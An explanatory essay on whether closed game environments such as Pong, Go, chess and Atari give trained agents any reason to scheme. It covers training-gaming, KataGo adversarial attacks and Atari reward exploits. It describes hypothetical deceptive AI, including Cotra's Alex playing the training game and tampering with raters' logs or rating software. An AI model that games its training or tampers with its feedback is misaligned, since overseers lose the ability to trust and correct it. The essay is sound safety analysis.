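# Closed Game Environments and Scheming: Training With No Overseer and No Exploitable Evaluator

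## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A closed game environment is a training world with fixed rules, where a learning program can only make game moves and a second program computes its reward. Programs that play Go, chess and Atari video games learned in such environments, as did the controllers of many simulated robots. During training, a rule, a counter or a formula scored their play without a human judge, and the training procedure adjusted the system toward higher scores.

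Writers on AI safety use "scheming" for a kind of deception in which an AI performs well in training because good performance will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. Nobody has reported scheming in the game agents. The claim is that this is partly because a closed game gave an agent nothing to gain from modeling its trainer.

The record alone is weak evidence for that. Carlsmith (2023) knew of no example of scheming that had arisen naturally in any AI, whatever its training, when he assessed in *Scheming AIs* how likely it is in advanced systems. The claim therefore has to rest on how training works, which one game is enough to show.

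### One game of Pong

Pong is an early video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth across a screen. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error using a score, a program called the agent plays the game in small steps called timesteps. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation (the pixels on the screen) and picks an action (paddle up, paddle down, or stay), and the game advances. Most timesteps bring no reward, but the agent receives +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when the ball gets past its own paddle. An episode is one game, which ends when one side reaches 21 points.

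The policy is the part that learns. It is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in observations and gives a probability for each action. Training looks for network weights that make the total reward up to the end of the episode as large as possible, usually with a discount, so that a point won soon counts for slightly more than a point won later. One of the simplest methods plays some games and then changes the weights θ by this rule:

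θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, G is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π makes that action more likely. The update moves them in that direction when G is positive and in the opposite direction when G is negative.

Consider a toy policy with a single weight, θ, where the probability of "up" is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the paddle goes up half the time. If it goes up, the agent wins the point, and α is 0.1, then the gradient is 0.5, so θ rises to 0.05 and the probability of "up" rises from 50% to about 51.25%. If the agent had lost the point, the probability would have fallen to about 48.75%. Competent play comes from a very large number of these small updates. Many Atari and Go systems used other update rules, but those also worked from observations, actions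 and a computed result.

The reward is used to compute the update, and the policy need not receive it as an input. Pong does show the score on the screen, but the policy receives it only as more pixels. The calculation also doesn't depend on where G came from. A policy can become excellent at Pong without representing reward or the people who decided what to reward. Carlsmith makes the general point that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely and leaves open what objective, if any, the system acquires.

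### Evaluators, overseers and two kinds of success

An evaluator is whatever turns behavior into a reward. It can be a rule, a score counter, a formula, a person, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgments to stand in for a person. An overseer is a person or system that watches the agent, judges it, and can correct or retrain it. One person can be both, and often is when training uses human ratings. In Pong, the evaluator is the score counter. The researchers are distant overseers who look at the learning curves and can stop the run but don't award points.

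Intended success is what the designers wanted the agent to achieve, and measured success is what the evaluator rewards. An agent can follow the measure literally, as AlphaZero does in the board game Hex, where each player tries to link two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, and it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing extra for speed. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes a position in which AlphaZero could have won at once but instead played a move that kept the win safe and delayed it by a turn. MoHex, a rival program, takes the immediate win because its programmers hard-coded that preference. If AlphaZero's designers wanted wins, measured and intended success agree here, but the same behavior would expose a gap between them if the designers had wanted short games.

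A scoring exploit is behavior that earns measured success without intended success by using a feature or fault of the game, the simulator or the score. In a well-known case, the agent steering a boat in a racing game collected points instead of finishing the race. Reward tampering goes further by changing the process that computes or delivers the reward, as the agent would have done if it had altered the score counter instead of earning points under the game's rules.

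Goal misgeneralization is a different failure because it can happen even when the training reward is entirely correct. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. It had learned a goal that fit the training reward but differed from the intended goal in a new situation.

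### Training-gaming and scheming

Unlike the failures above, those in the next group require an agent to know that it is in training. A trainer-modeling policy represents facts about its own training process and uses them to choose actions.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains a single powerful model, Alex, largely on human ratings. Alex "plays the training game" when it makes its behavior look as good as possible to the researchers and knowingly disregards their intent wherever that intent conflicts with reward. To do this, Alex needs what Cotra calls situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what outside forces shape it. She treats this awareness as a spectrum. Scripted video game characters are at the bottom and show no sign of being aware of anything outside the game. Mice, dogs, schoolchildren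 and Alex rank progressively higher.

Carlsmith adopted the term and defined it more precisely. On his definition, an AI is training-gaming if it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some component of the reward process, such as the sensor readings or the rating. He also noticed that Cotra's wording leaves unclear whether an AI can play the training game when reward and intent never conflict, and he says it can. This matters for closed games. A chess program that understood its training and played superbly for the sake of the +1 would be training-gaming in Carlsmith's sense. A strict reading of Cotra's definition would exclude it, because the program would have no conflicting intent to disregard. Carlsmith's version is better for discussing games, since the strict reading would settle by definition part of what is in dispute.

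Carlsmith then separates two motives for training-gaming, using an analogy to engineers who make widgets. An engineer who wants good performance reviews for their own sake is like an AI that values reward for itself, which Carlsmith calls terminal training-gaming. An engineer who wants good reviews in order to get a raise is like an AI that uses reward as a means to something else, which is instrumental training-gaming. An engineer who simply wants to make good widgets is not gaming anything, though the reviews may be just as good. Scheming is instrumental training-gaming that aims at power for the AI itself or for other AIs. An AI that sought high reward so that its designers would get raises would be training-gaming instrumentally, but not scheming.

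Scheming also needs a goal that outlasts the episode. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period in which consequences can affect the reward that shapes the model. He warns that a game of chess may not be an episode in this sense, even though it is the natural unit for a player. In the usual account, reward now would bring power later because training modifies systems that score badly, so a system with an unwanted goal protects that goal by scoring well. A Pong agent that schemed would have to represent that it was in training, care about something after the last point, and conclude that returning the ball now would help bring that about.

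### The claim in three parts

A closed game would give an agent no reason to do any of this because information about the world outside the game would not help it get more reward. Suppose that the next position and the reward depend only on the present position and the move, with the opponent's way of playing held constant. Then the best total reward still attainable depends only on the present position, and a policy that looks only at the position can attain it. A policy that also uses facts about who wrote the training code, what those people hoped for, and when the run will end can equal that total but cannot beat it, because these facts do not change what any move earns. This textbook property of such decision problems is the core of the claim.

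Whether it applies to a real training run depends on conditions that can fail separately.

1. *No overseer to deceive.* No person's judgment, and no model of a person's judgment, set the reward, so no one's mistakes or biases could pay.
2. *A sealed scorer.* No move available to the agent could alter the program that computed the reward or the record of it.
3. *An exact score.* Measured success matched intended success.

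A good score does not guarantee a sealed scorer. Ngo and colleagues show that tampering with the feedback mechanism can bring high reward under any reward function, even a perfect one. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, the supplement to her essay, Cotra lists ways Alex might do this, such as editing the logs that go to the raters or changing the rating software so that pressing "thumbs down" records a "thumbs up". A Pong program also runs on a computer that stores its reward in memory, but the list of available actions seals the scorer, because no sequence of paddle movements normally writes to that memory.

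An exact score is the hardest condition to meet, and automating the scoring does not guarantee one. A program can compute the same formula consistently for a billion timesteps even if the formula poorly represents what the designers wanted. Ngo and colleagues report that many agents with hard-coded reward functions learned to exploit them, in some cases through bugs in the training environment. Cotra remarks that many researchers think fully automated rewards carry a high risk of misalignment and are mostly optimistic about human feedback. The automated rewards she has in mind are proxies for good work, such as whether a piece of code compiled or how much computation a task used. The claim that automated scoring keeps agents honest concerns exact scores, such as the result of a chess game, which directly records who won.

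The argument about extra facts does not require an exact score. If the formula is wrong but depends only on the game, an exploit is another high-scoring line of play, and an agent can find it by trial and error without knowing that anyone would object. The claim therefore has a stronger and a weaker version. When all three conditions hold, the agent has no gap to exploit. When only the first two hold, gaps may exist, but knowledge of the trainer does not raise the best score an agent can get from them. That knowledge might still help an agent find a gap sooner, because knowing how programmers make mistakes suggests where to look. The argument covers only the best attainable score, not the speed of learning.

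### Where the claim comes from

In this three-part form, the claim combines ideas from several writers, none of whom was mainly concerned with games. The positive half comes from Ngo and colleagues, who expect future models to use information about themselves because doing so would earn more reward on many training tasks. For instance, a policy that must follow human requests benefits from knowing what people typically want from such systems. Pong contains no human requests, so training on it does not create the pressure they describe.

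Cotra comes closest to stating the negative half of the claim. She argues that straightforward honesty can earn as much reward as playing the training game only if the model never encounters a training situation where it could realize that dishonesty or manipulation would raise its reward. She thinks this would be very hard to arrange for Alex, her hypothetical model, but allows that engineers could conceivably build a training distribution so narrow that a simple rule of good behavior always earned the most reward. A closed game with an exact score is about the closest anyone has come to such a distribution.

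Still, the no-gain argument establishes only a tie between playing the training game and not playing it. Cotra suspects that the training game would remain the likelier result even then, though she does not defend the view in that essay. *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, an online essay on how AI systems might hide dangerous behavior, likewise finds no particular reason why perfect labels from trainers would disfavor the training game. On the other side, Carlsmith argues that a schemer has to use computation to work out why it should do well and to watch for a chance to escape, which may hurt its performance. The no-gain argument therefore removes a pressure toward modeling the trainer but adds little pressure against it, and a perfect score alone cannot show the motive behind it.

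The lack of scheming may also be explained by the agents rather than their environments. The agents did not know they were being trained, did no explicit reasoning, and had no prior knowledge of the world. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) notes that AlphaZero received no instruction beyond the rules. Cotra thought that even the models of 2022, including language models, lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. A program that has encountered only chess positions would probably not scheme in any environment, so it is a poor test of the closed environment's effect.

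## How Go and chess programs were scored

Go and chess come closest to meeting all three conditions because the rules of each game determine who wins. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

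The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to learn Go from the rules alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then applied a slightly more general form of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

### From the first move to the training target

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data. One network plays both sides. It takes a position s and computes two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ again stands for the weights. p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. v is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is.

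*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists AlphaZero's full input. For Go, the input consists of each side's stones in the latest eight positions and the color of the player to move. For chess, it also includes items such as castling rights and the number of moves played. Nothing in the input describes the training run.

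Before each move the program searches ahead. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated lines of play per move, and AlphaZero ran 800. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the probability the network first gave it, N counts how often the search has tried it, and k is a constant. Each move gets a bonus that shrinks every time the search tries it, so the search spreads out early and later concentrates on the moves that have done best. When a simulation reaches a new position, its value is the network's v, or the result under the rules if the game is over. The program turns the final visit counts into new move probabilities, π, and draws its move from them.

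The code that implements the rules also determines which moves are available. AlphaZero set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescaled the rest. It could only place a stone, move a piece or pass, so it had no way to tamper with the scorer. A language model that plays chess with access to the computer has other actions to choose from.

When both players have passed, the program counts the board and gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. It then goes back over the whole game and attaches a number z to each position, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position, with its search probabilities π and its z, becomes a training example. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

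l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third penalizes large weights (c was 0.0001).

Suppose the network gave Black a v of 0.6 in some position. The first term is 0.16 if Black won the game and 2.56 if Black lost, so a confident mistake produces a much larger correction. For the second term, suppose only three moves were legal, and the search gave them 70%, 20% and 10% while the network had given them 50%, 30% and 20%. The term is then about 0.89, and it would fall to about 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly.

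Here the result of a game trains v, v guides later searches, and p learns to imitate those searches. The result therefore affects a move's probability less directly than in the Pong rule, where the reward multiplied the change in that probability. The system's only outside evidence about success is still the outcome of finished games, real or simulated, as computed from the rules.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the three-day run and 29 million in a larger run of about 40 days, with no human intervention during training. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. AlphaGo Zero had an automatic test in which each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400. The test depended only on who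 won those games, and AlphaZero did not use it.

In chess, z can also be 0 for a draw, which the program declares after a threefold repetition or 50 moves without progress. Since 0 is halfway between −1 and +1, a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A draw has the same relative value in tournament chess, where it earns half a point.

### A five-by-five ending

The count in Go is easy to do by hand on a small board. In training, AlphaGo Zero used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system written for computer Go. Each side gets one point for every stone it has on the board. It also gets one point for every empty point from which a path through other empty points leads only to its own stones. Take this final position, where B is a black stone, W a white stone and a dot an empty point:

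```
.  .  B  W  .
.  .  B  W  W
.  B  B  W  .
B  B  B  W  W
.  B  W  W  .
```

Black has eight stones. The five empty points at the upper left and the one in the lower left corner touch only black stones, so Black has 14 points. White has eight stones and three empty points along the right edge, which makes 11. White also receives 0.5 points here for moving second, which rules out a tie. Black wins by 14 − 11.5 = 2.5 points. The program therefore sets z to +1 for every position in which Black was to move and to −1 for every position in which White was, regardless of the winning margin.

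The value of z depends only on which side wins, not on anyone's opinion of the play. The designers also wanted the program to win, since they set out to build a strong player and tested it in matches, so measured success and intended success agree for any single game.

Scoring a Go game between people requires a judgment that the computer rule leaves out. When the players finish, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning the opponent could certainly capture them if play continued, and remove those stones before counting. If they can't agree, they play on or ask a referee. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues chose Tromp-Taylor scoring for training because human scoring isn't well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. They used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games, so scoring differed slightly between training and matches.

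The two can differ on the small board. Suppose Black passes in the position above, White puts a stone on the second point of the second row, Black passes again, and White passes. White's extra stone has no room to form a living group, and Black could capture it in two moves. Human players would take it off the board, and Black would still win by 2.5.

Under Tromp-Taylor, the stone stays and earns White a point. The four empty points around it connect to stones of both colors, so they count for neither player. Black drops to 9 points, White has 12 plus 0.5, and White wins by 3.5.

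Black could have avoided this by capturing the stone before passing. The extra moves would not have lowered Black's score, because a point inside Black's territory counts for Black whether it is empty or holds a black stone. The two ways of scoring give the same winner as long as the players capture dead stones before they stop, and training under Tromp-Taylor gives a program a strong incentive to learn to do so.

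### Two shortcuts in the scoring

AlphaGo Zero's designers capped each game at 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. If a game reached the cap, the program scored the board as it stood. Silver, Hubert and colleagues kept a similar limit for AlphaZero. In chess and shogi, they based the limit on the typical length of a game and recorded any game that exceeded it as a draw.

In chess, that limit can make the score differ slightly from the result under ordinary rules. A losing player can turn a −1 into a 0 by prolonging the game until it reaches the limit, even from a position the opponent would eventually have won. The network could in principle learn to do this, because its chess input includes the move count. But its opponent is the same network and has an equal incentive to win before the limit. AlphaZero otherwise doesn't favor quick wins, as its delaying move in Hex showed,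 but the limit would make it favor them late in a long game. A limit based on typical game length should seldom have mattered, though. The Go network received no move count, although its search could reach the limit when simulating the end of a very long game.

Resignation lets the learner's own estimate end the game. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned when the value from its search fell below a threshold, and it recorded a loss for the side that resigned. This can preserve a mistake. If the network wrongly rates a position as lost, the program resigns and records −1, and training then lowers the estimate further.

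Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues guarded against this by switching resignation off in 10% of self-play games and playing those games to the end. The program could then measure how often a side that would have resigned went on to win, and it set the threshold automatically to keep that share below 5%. (AlphaZero's published resignation figure, an estimated win rate of 5%, is a separate setting that applied to its matches against other programs.)

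The remaining distortion is small. Suppose that sides below the threshold would win 5% of the time if they played on. Their true average result is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.90. If nine games in ten end in resignation and the tenth is played out, the average in the training data is −0.99. The network therefore learns to slightly undervalue positions that are nearly always lost.

A player could not gain by resigning, since that earns the worst possible result. It could exploit the scoring by steering the game into a position that the network wrongly rated as hopeless for the opponent, who would then resign a game that was still winnable. However, the games played to the end would include some of those positions, with a z of +1 for the side that would otherwise have resigned, and training on them would push the estimate for that side back up. Training also did not reward the network for biasing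 its estimates, because the loss function treats z as a fixed number and improves only when v moves toward it.

Both shortcuts could in principle be exploited, though only very slightly. To exploit them, an agent would have needed to know the move count or the weak spots in the network's evaluation of positions. Knowing why the designers wanted to save computation would not have helped.

### An attack that won on the count

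*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) later tested how well the rule matches the intention by training an adversary solely to beat KataGo. KataGo is a strong open-source Go program by David Wu that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could only place stones or pass, but during its search it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move. It learned only from its own moves, and it faced stronger versions of KataGo as its win rate rose. It used information about its opponent, which is part of the game, but none about the people who trained it.

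Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. They estimated that, without search, the network was about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by the same trick as White on the small board. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the rest, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed, and the program scored the board. The adversary got points for its corner, which contained no enemy stones, but KataGo got none for the empty points in its much larger area because some of the adversary's stones were still there.

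A Go player would hardly call this a defeat, because under human rules the stray stones are dead and KataGo has won easily. Wang and colleagues accept that a person might well have passed in the same position. They also report a suspicion that KataGo passed early because it had been configured or trained to play like a human. They reply that they had disabled the optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was configured to use.

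The answer resolves the question about settings better than the question about training. KataGo learned under many rule sets, and Wu estimates that variants of Tromp-Taylor made up between a few percent and 20% of its training data, depending on which minor differences one counts. The program could have learned to pass in won positions from the rest of the data, in which case it applied a sensible habit under the wrong rules.

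Whether this was a scoring exploit depends on whose intention sets the standard. It was an exploit by the standard of what human players mean by winning, because the adversary won because of how the score was counted. If the aim was to win under the stated rules, the adversary did that, and KataGo blundered by passing. In either case, the difference between the two standards comes from a published rule, and KataGo could have removed it by playing on.

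Wang and colleagues fixed this by preventing KataGo from passing until all its legal moves lay inside territory that the opponent could never take from it. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The restriction barely weakened KataGo, which still won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted version when neither side used search. The trick also worked less well when KataGo looked ahead. Against KataGo with eight visits per move (the number of positions its search examines), the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search in full, but only 15% when it modeled KataGo as playing without search.

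### An attack that beat the player

After that loophole was closed, the same training method produced an adversary that exploits a different weakness. It leads KataGo into building a large group of stones that forms a closed loop around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo loses so many stones that it loses the game under any scoring system.

Search helped much less here. At 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing restriction. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72%. This estimate comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

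The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but it can't really play Go. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, shows it losing by 65.5 and 36.5 points to Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go. (The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo.) The team regards these results as a sign that the adversary had found a specific flaw in KataGo rather than a better way to play.

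People can also exploit the flaw. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat the strongest KataGo bot on an online Go server in 14 of 15 games without computer help. In the game he lost, he captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Pelrine served only as the opponent, and the rules of the game still determined the outcome.

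The scorer correctly gave the win to the side that had won in every game, and KataGo's designers would have agreed with it. KataGo misread the board. In a typical loss, it predicted a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and it often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. KataGo seems to have been trying to win and to have badly misjudged how close it was, so this doesn't look like goal misgeneralization either.

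KataGo's developer tried to remove the flaw through training. From December 2022, a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with such loops. This worked against the original adversary, which at one point won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. It did not work for long against an adversary that kept training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others, and new adversaries beat all three.

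| Defense | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training, May 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
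| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Loop, new adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Loop, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Loop, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Different network design | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The gift attack is the only attack in the table that doesn't use a loop. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a spot where it then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marked the moves the rule made illegal. The sacrifice would have been pointless without the rule too, so this was another blunder in play, unrelated to how the program counted the result.

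In the nine-round defense, the team alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary in the series at moderate search. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on that KataGo, won most games at 512 visits but nearly always lost at 4,096. The defenses made attacks harder but did not rule them out. People find all these loops about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

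The last row of the table reports a test of an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. He suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their program won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained adversary also beat it with a loop.

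That leaves self-play as a likely cause, Tseng and colleagues think, though they haven't demonstrated it. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may never see the positions it misjudges. KataGo's designers wanted a program that could beat anyone, but its training measured results almost entirely against itself. The score was accurate for every game played, but it didn't cover the kinds of game that never came up. Tseng and colleagues propose three remedies that leave the scoring rule unchanged: a larger and more varied set of attacks to train against, training methods that might discover such attacks on their own, and programs that keep learning while they are under attack.

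## How Atari agents were scored and what they exploited

Atari agents also trained on a reward computed by a program, but it came from the score that game programmers had designed for human players, not from a rule about winning. Researchers liked these games partly because outsiders had made them, so nobody could bias the test toward a favorite method. But this also meant that nobody had designed the points to measure what the researchers wanted.

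### From the joystick to the reward

Much of this research ran on the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented as a test of whether one program could learn many different games. It reproduces the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory and a joystick with one button. An emulator called Stella, a program that imitates the console's hardware, runs the original game code. In the standard setup, one step goes like this:

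1. The agent receives the current screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels.
2. It chooses one of 18 actions, which are the nine positions of the joystick with the button pressed or not.
3. Stella runs the game code with that input. The code moves the objects on the screen and updates the score in the console's memory.
4. ALE looks up the new score and subtracts the old one. The difference is the reward.
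5. ALE checks whether the game has ended. If it has, the episode ends too.

An agent whose score goes from 200 to 230 gets a reward of 30. Each game needs its own short piece of code for steps 4 and 5. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the announcement of a later platform with a wider range of games, mentions that with Atari the software can read the measure of success directly from the running program's memory. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of the console. By 2017, a standard training run used 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed.

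Two of the three conditions behind the claim hold here. No person judged the play, and the agent could affect the score only by moving the joystick. One of the first ALE agents took the console's 1,024 bits of memory as input instead of the screen. It could in effect read the score counter, but it could still change the score only with the joystick, and it did no better than the agents that used the screen.

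Atari games lacked an exact score, as the first results showed. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, an agent that did nothing beat every learning agent that Bellemare and colleagues tried. These games take points away for losing, and an agent that doesn't play loses none. In Tennis, an agent can go forever without serving, so ALE needed an optional frame limit to end such games. The games were designed without a score penalty for stalling. But stalling was also a failure to learn, since an agent that could win rallies would have scored more.

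Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) later warned in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximize its score by going around a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

### What trainers did to the score

Trainers usually processed ALE's reward before the learning algorithm used it, and reward clipping changed it the most. Pong awards one point at a time, while other games award hundreds, so it is hard to find learning algorithm settings that suit both. DeepMind's DQN (Deep Q-Network), which in 2015 reached human level on a large share of Atari games with a single method, dealt with this by clipping every gain to +1 and every loss to −1.

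DQN learns a value q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, which is an estimate of all the reward still to come. After a step, training moves that estimate toward

r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can either score 100 points at once or score 1 point on each of the next ten steps, with nothing afterwards. On raw points, the first option is worth 100 and the second about 9.6. Clipping reduces the value of the first to 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

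In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) saw this happen in Bowling, one of 61 games on which they trained two successors of DQN. A strike knocks down all the pins with one ball, and a spare knocks them down with two. By their account, a run of only strikes brings one large reward of 300, which clipping cut to 1. Their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock down the pins one by one. The on-screen score measured bowling well enough, but the trainers' clipping created a gap between bowling well and earning reward.

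Agents trained on raw points can go wrong in a different way, by concentrating on whatever scores the most points, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) found this when it left rewards unclipped. In Space Invaders, its best agent hit the high-scoring mother ship every time it crossed the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear, so that it could score points for each new one, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out. The gap between points and the main objective came from the games' design, because the programmers had set the point values.

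Most Atari games give the player several lives. DQN's trainers also ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, although they tested it on whole games. Ending the episode cuts off all later reward, so the agent learns to avoid dying, and a plan that gives up a life for points later in the game earns none of those points in training. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because using the loss of a life as a signal gives the agent game-specific help and partly because earlier work had found that doing so can hurt performance.

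Trainers also limited how long a game could last, to five minutes in Machado and colleagues' tests and 30 minutes in many others. In easy games such as Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and about six times higher under the longer limit. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the cap with a rule that stops a game after five minutes without any reward. They still needed some limit because an emulator bug could freeze BattleZone, after which more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

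As with AlphaZero's move limit, an Atari agent could gain from knowing how much time was left. It could take more risks near the end, when dying would lose it few points. But the screen doesn't show how many frames remain before the cap.

### Learning a game by heart

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In almost every game, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) started from the same state, and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore earn a high score by memorizing one good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. The score was correct, but researchers wanted agents that respond to what happens in the game.

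Some of Machado's team had written a program called the Brute to exploit this. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to stop memorization. At every frame, ALE has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action therefore takes effect at once 75% of the time and exactly one frame late about 19% of the time. A memorized routine with 20 changes of action would run exactly on time in only about 0.3% of attempts. The table gives the average scores the team reported after 50 million frames of training.

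| Game | Brute, original ALE | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original ALE | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost more than half its score in every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed, so DQN had probably learned to react to the screen. The gap the Brute exploited came from how the console and its emulator work. Unusually, researchers found the gap first and then wrote the program to exploit it.

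Choices like these can change a result nearly as much as a better algorithm does. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, one of DQN's successors, with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, its median score over the games was 2.6%, compared with 4.2% in the originally published results. That drop is nearly as large as the difference they found between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same conditions.

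### A counter that rolled over and a loop that paid badly

In Asterix, the score reset to zero when it reached one million. ALE calculates reward by subtracting the previous score from the current one, so it turned the reset into a reward of −1,000,000. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's scores climb to a million and then fall to random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly and completing the game many times before it died. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

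This bug came from the interaction between the game and ALE. The score counter rolled over when it ran out of digits, and ALE treated the drop as a loss. No agent gained from the bug, which penalized good play and could make a weaker agent look better. An agent that stopped at 900,000 would rank above one that passed a million and finished with 100,000 on the counter. Clipping probably limited the damage to training, because the learner would have received the penalty as −1, the same as any other loss. An agent trained on raw points would have had a reason to stop just short of a million. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest ignoring any reward below −1,000, because none of the 61 games has a genuine penalty that large.

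In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same one repeatedly until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The rule that stops a game after five minutes without reward could not interrupt these loops, because the agent kept earning rewards.

The loop didn't produce a good score, though it looks like a scoring exploit. The game's design made the loop possible, and the learning method kept the agent in it, because a few random moves seldom take an agent far enough from a steady source of small rewards to find something better. Clipping may have made a related problem worse in Kangaroo, where the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Even if finishing a level earns more points, the clipped reward is the same.

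### Two ways to score in Q*bert

The loops in Q*bert yielded higher scores. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase them, and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Q*bert was one of eight games on which Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s.

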